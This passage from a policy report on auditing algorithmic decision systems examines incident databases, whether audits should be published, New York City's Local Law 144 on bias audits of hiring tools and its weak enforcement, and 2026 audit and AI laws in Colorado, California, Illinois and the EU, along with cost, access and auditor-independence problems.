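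Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect cases from many organisations. If another city's rent model has misread landlords' letters, the benefit office can test its own model before anyone complains. Past cases also help with impact assessments, because they show real harms that planners might not think of.

The number of entries in a database is not a rate of harm. Suppose one system handles 500,000 people and harms 500 of them, and 2% of those cases reach the database, making ten reports. A second system handles 10,000 people and harms 100, of whom 5% are reported, making five. The first system has twice as many reports, although a person's risk of harm from it is a tenth as high.

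A researcher can't calculate a rate of harm from a database of incidents alone, because it doesn't show how many people each system dealt with or what share of the harm was reported. That share depends partly on who is harmed. A wrongly arrested man may find a journalist, but a subtenant who waits six weeks may not report the delay because he assumes everyone waits that long. The share also changes over time, so a rise in reports could mean more harm, more use of AI, a new legal duty to report or a few people who report often. One entry may concern a single person or thousands. As with the 480 incidents discussed earlier, faults that organisations fix quietly rarely appear.

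A few reports are still a good reason to measure how often an error occurs. If three applicants complain that the software misread their landlords' letters, the office should pull a random sample of applications with such letters and calculate the share that the software misread.

### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments. They looked for any documented effect, from press coverage to a ban. The effect of most of the academic work was unclear. Of the studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstracts.

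Journalists' audits had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and the technology news outlet The Markup helped lead to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using one of its advertising tools for housing ads. Campaigners often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities. Regulators can impose penalties themselves, as Britain's data protection authority did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

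The comparison favours the journalists and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues searched the academic conferences systematically, but outside academia they picked prominent organisations, whose failed investigations are easy to overlook. Their sample also leaves out journals such as *Science*, which published the health-care study that led a manufacturer to revise its score. Academic work may also take years to have an effect. So the review can't show that a journalist's audit is more likely to succeed than an academic's.

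Its explanation of why some audits succeed is more useful. Audits had more effect when they named a specific product, a specific fault and the response they wanted. Who carried out the audit, and whether it came before or after launch, seemed to matter less. Critics found the audit commissioned by HireVue, a candidate-screening company, too general to support any particular demand. HireVue said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

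A precise criterion can be effective when a court enforces it, as a case in Buenos Aires shows. The law allowed the city to use its facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system as unconstitutional, and in 2022 a court ordered technical examinations. These found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who rely on an account by CELS. The system was then ruled unconstitutional.

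The examiners had a clear rule and records to compare with it. A court also backed them, so the city couldn't refuse access as the authorities in Telangana did. Testing how accurately the cameras recognised faces would have missed the problem, which was whom the operators searched for.

### Publishing an audit or keeping it confidential

Eticas's two unreleased audits in Latin America covered the child-welfare model and a job-matching system with a database of more than 25,000 job seekers. The audits ended very differently, but in both cases the people affected had no findings to use in a complaint because the reports weren't released. Outsiders also couldn't ask what either government had done about the findings.

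Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits lead to accountability through publication rather than regulation. The two unreleased reports fit that view, but Buenos Aires and Amsterdam fit it less well. In Buenos Aires, a court obtained the evidence and had the power to act on it, and Amsterdam shelved Smart Check because of its own pilot results. Publication seems to matter most when no court, regulator or council has both the facts and the power to intervene, which is common.

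Publishing the audit also lets other cities that are thinking of buying the same model learn from it, and lets other experts find mistakes in it. An office that expects readers may take more care over its reply.

Some of the reasons for confidentiality are good. A table that shows 12 subtenants in one district could identify them. Details of a security hole help attackers until someone fixes it. Staff may speak more frankly to an auditor if their words won't appear in a newspaper, and a company may commission more thorough audits if it doesn't fear that the findings will be used in court. Luminos.Law, a firm that audits AI for companies, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". That may persuade cautious clients to look for faults when they otherwise wouldn't, but Birhane and colleagues found little evidence of what such audits changed. Nobody has measured how many fewer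 audits companies would commission if publication were compulsory.

As with an impact assessment, these reasons mostly justify withholding or delaying particular details, not the whole report. The benefit office could publish the scope, criteria and method, the results for each group, the supplier's reply and the decision that followed. It could remove names, merge very small groups and withhold details of a security flaw for, say, 90 days while the supplier repairs it. The council committee would receive the full version, with a reason for each omission from the published one.

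The office should write the publication date into the auditor's contract before the work begins, because once the findings are in, people embarrassed by them will have a strong reason to call them confidential.

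## New York City's hiring-tool audits as a test case

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of software that scores, ranks or sorts people applying for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate such audits for commercial products, which makes it the longest trial of compulsory auditing so far.

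### What the law requires and leaves out

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, which contains the law and the department's rules, sets three conditions for using a covered tool:

- An independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
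- At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The law bars auditors who helped to build, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor, so in the terms used earlier this is a second-party audit. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

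The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Illinois went further in January 2026 by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). New York's audits have to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so a tool could reject everyone over 50 without the audit showing it. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules don't specify what access or evidence an auditor needs, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

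The biggest gap is in which tools the law covers. Under the rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that gives a program's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same program but swaps the weights of the score and the interview doesn't. Neither candidates nor researchers can see these weights.

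### Calculating an audit result

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to an employer, and its tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80.

American employers compare this number with the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. This is a rule of thumb and does not decide whether an employer broke the law. The women's ratio of 0.80 just meets the threshold, and would have been 0.79 if the tool had selected one woman fewer.

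The rule takes no account of sample size. With 700 applicants, a ten-point gap would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the employer has good reason to investigate even though the ratio passes. In very small groups, the ratio can fail by chance. In the city's own worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79 against white men, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unreliable results but can leave the tool's treatment of the smallest groups unchecked.

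A ratio of selection rates can also make a disparity look small when a tool accepts nearly everyone. If it passes 95% of men and 77% of women, the ratio is 0.81, but the tool rejects women more than four times as often as men. Like any comparison of selection rates, the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picked the people who would have done the job well. The conflicts between fairness measures described earlier arise when that is considered too.

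Many hiring tools produce a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then compares the groups' scoring rates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this method can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but their point is easy to check. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of those are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

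Pooling causes a similar problem. Employers that use the same tool may share one audit, provided each contributes any data it has from using the tool. In this invented example, a large employer's even results hide a small employer's bad ones:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
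| Shared audit | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 560 of 1,200 (47%) | 0.93 |

Both employers could post the pooled figure of 0.93. Pooling can also create a gap that neither employer has. If one employer selects 60% of its applicants and attracts mostly men, and another selects 20% and attracts mostly women, the combined figures will show women doing much worse even if each employer selects men and women at the same rate.

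### Who posted an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

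The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have chosen not to publish its audit, or posted it where the students couldn't find it. It may also have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that completed a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which was probably true of some, though outsiders couldn't check.

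The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent the whole city and provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The list that the researchers drew from also included employers they already knew had posted an audit, which may have raised the 5% figure. Other counts are similarly low. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

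Even candidates who found an audit got limited help from it, because none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to avoid the tool. A candidate who understood the ratios would still not know whether human recruiters were any fairer than the tool, because no law makes employers disclose bias among recruiters.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports. Each audit covered one tool used for one kind of position. The team could find a 2024 successor to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

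In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, spread over 13 different reports with about 30 ratios each. Both findings can be true, because if 2% of ratios are low and fall at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. For the same reason, a single low ratio in a long table is weak evidence of bias, particularly if the group is small. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

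Missing data is a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must state how many people they left out, but not how much including them could change the results. Gerchick and colleagues estimated this by assigning all the missing applicants to one group and assuming that the tool selected either none or all of them. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants didn't give their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall to 120 of 400, or 30%, and their ratio to 0.60. If it selected every one, their ratio would rise to 1.10.

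In this worst case, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers recognise that this estimate is far too pessimistic, since the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. Even so, an employer can't honestly call a tool unbiased based on a ratio that might change this much.

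Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit will find roughly equal results for every group whatever the tool does. Other reports seemed to share results across employers. Audits of HireVue tools posted by several companies contained many identical figures, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company that posted the audit.

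The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. After industry lobbying, the definition of a covered tool had narrowed so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Wright and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, report that auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts are recollections from people who sell audits, not a count, but they are consistent with employers' incentive to withhold poor results.

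An employer with a bad audit result has to weigh a city fine for not publishing it against the risk of a lawsuit if it does. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could serve as evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. The federal part of that legal risk may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices with unequal effects. This could make employers less afraid to publish, but it would also remove one of the few consequences that a bad audit could have, since the city's law imposes none.

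### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. One company can have several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

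Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that conducts many of these audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had therefore published something, so the review could find faults in their audits but not an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

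The department relied on complaints to find the others. To test this, the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had testified in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints. The low number was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because complaints could fail to reach the department and candidates rarely know a tool has scored them unless the employer gives notice.

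Mayuga also testified that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department could have gotten some expertise from the city's technology office, but the comptroller's staff found that it had largely failed to consult that office or use its own procedures for formal investigations.

Sources disagree on whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller thinks it may do so but rarely does. The law's text better supports the comptroller's view, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct any violation and doesn't mention a complaint as a condition. However, it gives the department no specific right to inspect an employer's software.

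The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that audits are renewed each year, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations. But it refused to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had identified. So the improvements should mostly affect employers that someone has already reported or that have already published an audit.

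Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) listed the early cases in April. They concerned delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, and none was under Local Law 144. Levine's record makes action against employers more likely, but the larger budget and new strategy do not guarantee penalties.

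### Which part of the design failed

Better enforcement would not have fixed the flaws in the metric. Even if every employer with a covered tool had posted an audit on time and the department had checked each one against the rules, a tool that put four times as many men as women on a shortlist could still have scored 1.00, and an employer with a ratio of 0.60 could still have posted 0.93. The rules permit both results. An audit that used each employer's own cut-off and data would avoid both problems, though small employers would often have too few applicants for a clear answer.

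Even with a perfect metric, employers would still have decided for themselves whether they needed an audit, and most of those that answered Wright and colleagues had decided that they didn't. This discretion is probably the main reason so few audits exist, though the evidence is thin because only 26 employers completed the survey. It also makes enforcement much harder, because to prove a single violation an inspector may have to establish how much weight a hiring manager gave to a score compared with an interview. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then prove a violation by showing that such a system had not been audited.

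The department's own failures are easier to identify. The definition of a covered tool didn't prevent it from answering complaints or noticing faults in 32 documents that others had collected for it. But even a diligent department couldn't have used this law to make an employer abandon a biased tool. The city relied on candidates to avoid such tools and on employers to want better ones. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs. Human recruiters presumably screen its candidates now, and the company doesn't have to publish the recruiters' selection rates.

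## Why these checks are rare and what would make them common

New York's employers have a legal duty to commission an audit, but most organisations that use AI on people don't, and few volunteer. Auditors who answered the 2022 survey *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the two main barriers were potential clients who won't agree to an audit and the cost of the work. The survey is old for this field, and most of its 152 respondents had never worked on an audit, but participants in NIST's 2025 workshops on monitoring had much the same complaints.

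### Duties that are weak or late

A legal duty could overcome clients' reluctance, but none of the five laws below, all passed or amended in 2026, would require the benefit office or its supplier to commission an independent audit. Illinois requires yearly audits, but only of major developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Must anyone commission an audit? | What the law does | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
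| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Not for systems like the rent model, though some others need an outside assessment | Requires documentation, risk management, monitoring and, from some deployers, an impact assessment | December 2027; August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Requires notices, explanations, correction of data and human review | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
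| California SB 813 | No | Creates an official designation for expert auditors | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Makes certain auditors register and sets rules on their independence | Registry due by January 2029 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year | Requires independent audits of major developers of the most advanced models | Signed in July 2026 |

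Even after December 2027, the company that sells the rent model would assess for itself whether the model meets the EU's requirements. The AI Act requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval.

Colorado has gone further and dropped duties altogether. Its 2024 act, the first broad AI law in the United States, was due to apply from 30 June 2026. In April, a federal court blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The lawsuit, by Elon Musk's xAI, could still delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

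The replacement removed the duty to carry out impact assessments. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the digital rights group EPIC, it also removed the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the duty to run a risk-management programme, and reports to the attorney general. The legislature made these changes before any deployer had to complete an assessment, so nobody can tell whether the assessments would have worked.

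The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, does give some rights to people affected by automated decisions. A deployer must tell them that it uses the technology in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans or public benefits. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained employee who can overrule the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers about significant updates, and both must keep records for three years.

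Those records would help an auditor, but individual rights are a poor way to discover a pattern. A subtenant could learn how the ranking affected her own claim, but not that subtenants with valid claims wait longer than leaseholders. Somebody would have to compare the groups to find that out, and the law makes nobody responsible for doing so. It is also unclear whether the law would cover the rent model. The law covers public benefits, and a ranking can count as influencing a decision. But it exempts routine "administrative routing" that doesn't materially influence access to a benefit, and the office could argue that its model only chooses a queue.

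Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need two fifths of one extra post.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the change to worries about overregulation. It gives the same explanation for the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

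California's governor signed two laws on auditing in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements", which is misleading. Under SB 813, a state agency will write criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows companies to operate an AI system without an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

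AB 1405 has more force, but only over auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law doesn't specify which companies need such an audit. The registration rule probably leaves journalists free to test a product from outside, since they don't examine a company's internal controls, though an express exemption would have been clearer.

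For now, someone could become a registered auditor in California and have no clients, but a duty to commission audits may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California had taken the first step towards the infrastructure for later requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Cost and staff

Participants at the NIST workshops repeatedly told Rao and colleagues that thorough monitoring is expensive. The costs include paying people to check a system's output, computing time for large models, and contact with users. One participant also complained that even studies exempt from the rules on research with human subjects can wait months for approval. Another warned that an organisation with too few AI experts risks "blind spots and overconfidence", because nobody there knows what to monitor.

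These costs burden small organisations the most. Suppose an audit of the rent model costs $50,000. The benefit office handles 12,000 applications a year, so it would pay about $4 per application. A small town with 600 applications a year would pay about $83 per application.

Towns could make the audit much cheaper by sharing it. If 20 such towns use the same model, they could split the $40,000 cost of examining the model and its supplier, and each pay another $10,000 for an analysis of its own claims. The cost would fall to $20 per application. The towns should still report their results separately, because combined figures can hide bad results in one town, a problem that can also arise under New York's law.

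A lighter check may also be enough to find the most obvious problems. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas carried out 13 short assessments of AI systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with GIZ, Germany's development agency. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that every assessment found risks the teams could act on. In Uganda, for example, the assessors of a tool that estimates coffee yields recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' personal details before any public release. The method is public, so other teams don't have to design their own.

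The paper describes the budgets as modest but gives no prices. Most of the systems were also at an early stage, when changes are cheap. The assessments are therefore good evidence that an early check is worth doing, but much weaker evidence that a small town could afford to audit a live system.

### Why companies may prefer not to know

A company that pays for monitoring is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring into a product unless customers will pay extra for it. The participants also described developers who still "move fast and break things" in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

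Looking for problems can create legal risks too. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran the audit firm Parity, as saying that many legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. An internal auditor at a social media company said people there didn't want to investigate their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. Many respondents make a living from audits or campaign for them, so they may be too cynical about companies. But employers in New York who paid for an audit and then declined to post it seem to have made a similar calculation.

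Colorado's law could give companies slightly more reason not to check their systems. Until 2030, a company that breaks the rules normally gets 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general may skip this period if the company knew about the violation. A company that never checks whether its notices go out may therefore be safer from a lawsuit than one that checks, finds a fault and is slow to fix it.

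The simplest remedy is to put the same duty to check on every competitor at once, and another is to reward the companies that check. The teams in the 13 assessments cooperated willingly, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that those who followed every recommendation got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for public contracts and no easier access to funding. A city could give extra points in a tender to suppliers that publish recent audits. The points would have to depend on the quality of the audit and the repairs that followed, because rewarding good results would encourage suppliers to choose easy tests.

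### When the supplier holds the records

In the 2022 survey, none of the internal auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of the hired contractors and 50% of the outsiders did. These percentages are based on very few people, since only 16 contractors and 11 outsiders took part. Among all auditors surveyed, 42% needed but lacked reports of harm after launch, and 40% needed but lacked the system's outputs or decisions.

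Deployers can have just as little information about the systems they use. One workshop participant could not tell what outside suppliers would do with the organisation's data. Others struggled to check new features as fast as suppliers released them. Suppliers sometimes have good reasons to refuse access. Their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent, and they may have promised confidentiality to other customers.

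Outsiders who collect their own data risk breaking the law. A journalist who audits algorithms told the survey's researchers that the biggest barrier was probably the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which can make it a crime to violate a website's terms of service. One federal court had ruled that the act doesn't cover research into algorithmic discrimination, but in 2022 courts were still divided.

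These obstacles are the best argument for independent audits with guaranteed access. An auditor with a legal right to the records doesn't need the goodwill of a company that may have something to hide, and the company can't avoid a bad result by withholding data. The auditor can also combine the supplier's records with the deployer's, which is the only way to follow a claim from the form to the payment. In the cases described earlier, court-appointed examiners in Buenos Aires found thousands of unlawful searches, while Amnesty International never got the data to learn how often Telangana's welfare system made errors.

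In the survey of people who work in or near the audit trade, 95% wanted the law to require audits, with 42% favoring audits of every AI system and 53% favoring audits of high-stakes systems only. Most (82%) also thought that auditors or their clients should have to disclose at least the main results.

A right of access increases the risk to applicants' privacy, because it lets more people see their bank statements. An auditor can reduce that risk by working on the office's own computers and taking away only totals.

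The benefit office can write access into its contract, but a small buyer may struggle to get the supplier to agree. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the same weakness in countries that are a small part of a foreign supplier's market, where the documentation, the training process and the people affected may all be in different jurisdictions. Small buyers would do better to negotiate together.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

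A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a different one next year. It can also make an audit hard to distinguish from marketing. The hiring company pymetrics paid two academics to audit its software. They examined the code and tested it on deliberately biased data, which is more than many audits do. They presented the work at a leading conference. The company then advertised it as a "third-party audit", although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

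Even honest auditors have little power to make clients act on their findings. In the survey, 80% had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65% had no commitment from clients to fix problems by a set date.

California's AB 1405 deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. A registered auditor may not:

- have a financial or business relationship with the client, apart from a reasonable fee, that would be likely to affect their judgement
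- audit a system or process that they helped to design or run
- look for a job with the client during the audit
- assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the client in the past 12 months.

Auditors must also report any gaps in their evidence or access, keep their records for ten years, and let their staff report misconduct to the state. SB 813 adds that a designated organisation may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

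Under AB 1405, the client still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, which no one is required to publish. The legislature also dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors working for a client for 12 months after an audit, so they can accept a job with the client as soon as their part in the audit ends.

A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the client, and there is good evidence for this from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the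 plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness. Still, the experiment tested the main worry about paid auditors. A city could copy the arrangement by having suppliers pay into a fund from which a public office hires the auditors.

### Can an audit do harm?

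Some critics think more audits could make matters worse. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the German Marshall Fund, that an inadequate audit gives false assurance and lets a company take credit for work it hasn't done. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that focusing on audits can strengthen large companies, distract from more fundamental reforms and leave the burden on those with the fewest resources.

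This could happen at the benefit office. Suppose an audit finds that the gap between subtenants and leaseholders is within five points, and the city announces that its model is fair. The tenants' association thinks the city shouldn't rank people who need rent money at all. Before the audit, it could make that argument to the council on equal terms. Now it has to argue against an official finding. To challenge that finding, it would need data, a statistician and perhaps a lawyer, and it has no tax money to pay for them, as the city did for its audit.

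The law can turn this advantage into immunity from lawsuits. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected AI companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a system that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Someone harmed by a certified system could have lost the right to compensation because an auditor had missed the fault. The final law dropped this immunity. A company can still cite an audit in court, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

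The critics are right that an audit can settle a narrow question and appear to settle a larger one, though nobody has counted how often this happens. But without audits, the tenants' association would have no figures on how long subtenants wait, and the city could still call its model fair.

Several safeguards would answer much of the criticism. The law should never grant immunity in return for an audit. Any public claim based on an audit should state what the auditor tested and what they left out. The city could also pay for an expert chosen by the tenants' association. These safeguards would not satisfy critics who want lawmakers to ban some uses of AI, but lawmakers could still pass such bans.

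### Rules before standards

Business groups object that lawmakers are regulating audits before anyone has agreed how to do them. Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 "premature". Its representative told a committee that without objective standards, the state could not judge auditors' quality, and a registry of auditors would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same committee that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

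The Chamber has the stronger argument here, because AI auditors have little comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's books. In the 2022 survey, only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would define an audit too narrowly. New York's impact ratio can miss serious discrimination, which suggests that she was right.

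Different rules in different places make the problem worse. An employer that uses the same hiring tool in three places will need an annual table of impact ratios for New York, notices and human reviews for Colorado, and risk management and monitoring for the EU. Little of the work for one helps with the others. A large company can hire lawyers to handle this, while a small one may decide not to use the tool, or use it without complying and hope not to be caught.

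California's legislature considered a version of SB 813 under which a new state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI. The final law has no such commission. The agency must consider existing standards when it designates auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where these exist. The Chamber's main criticism was of an earlier draft, but it still applies to the final law.

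The objection is less persuasive as a reason to do nothing, because many useful duties don't depend on experts agreeing on a standard. Experts may never agree on one measure of fairness for rent offices and hospitals, and some of the researchers whom Rao and colleagues cite expect any standard written today to be inadequate within a year. But a company can still keep a log of versions and decisions, let an auditor see it, and publish the criteria it chose and the results. If lawmakers required these steps first, standards bodies would have many more real audits to learn from.

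### Is money the real obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare in the Global South mainly because nobody is required to pay for them. They accept that skilled auditors are scarce, but argue that more people will learn to audit once there is paid work. Every project in their own record happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to fund it, not because the law required it.

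If that is right, a small number of organisations could change the situation quickly. The paper estimates that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, and that about a dozen institutions provide most of it. As far as the two researchers know, none of them makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Setting aside 2% of the money would provide $7 million to $12 million a year for such evaluation. Governments spend little on oversight too. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which about $21 million, or less than 0.5%, is for oversight and governance.

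The paper asks funders to make five commitments:

- Require independent evaluation, in proportion to the system's power over people, and include its cost in the project's budget.
- Measure effects on people instead of the model's performance, and rely on local experts and communities to establish what those effects are.
- Add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on applicants and finished projects.
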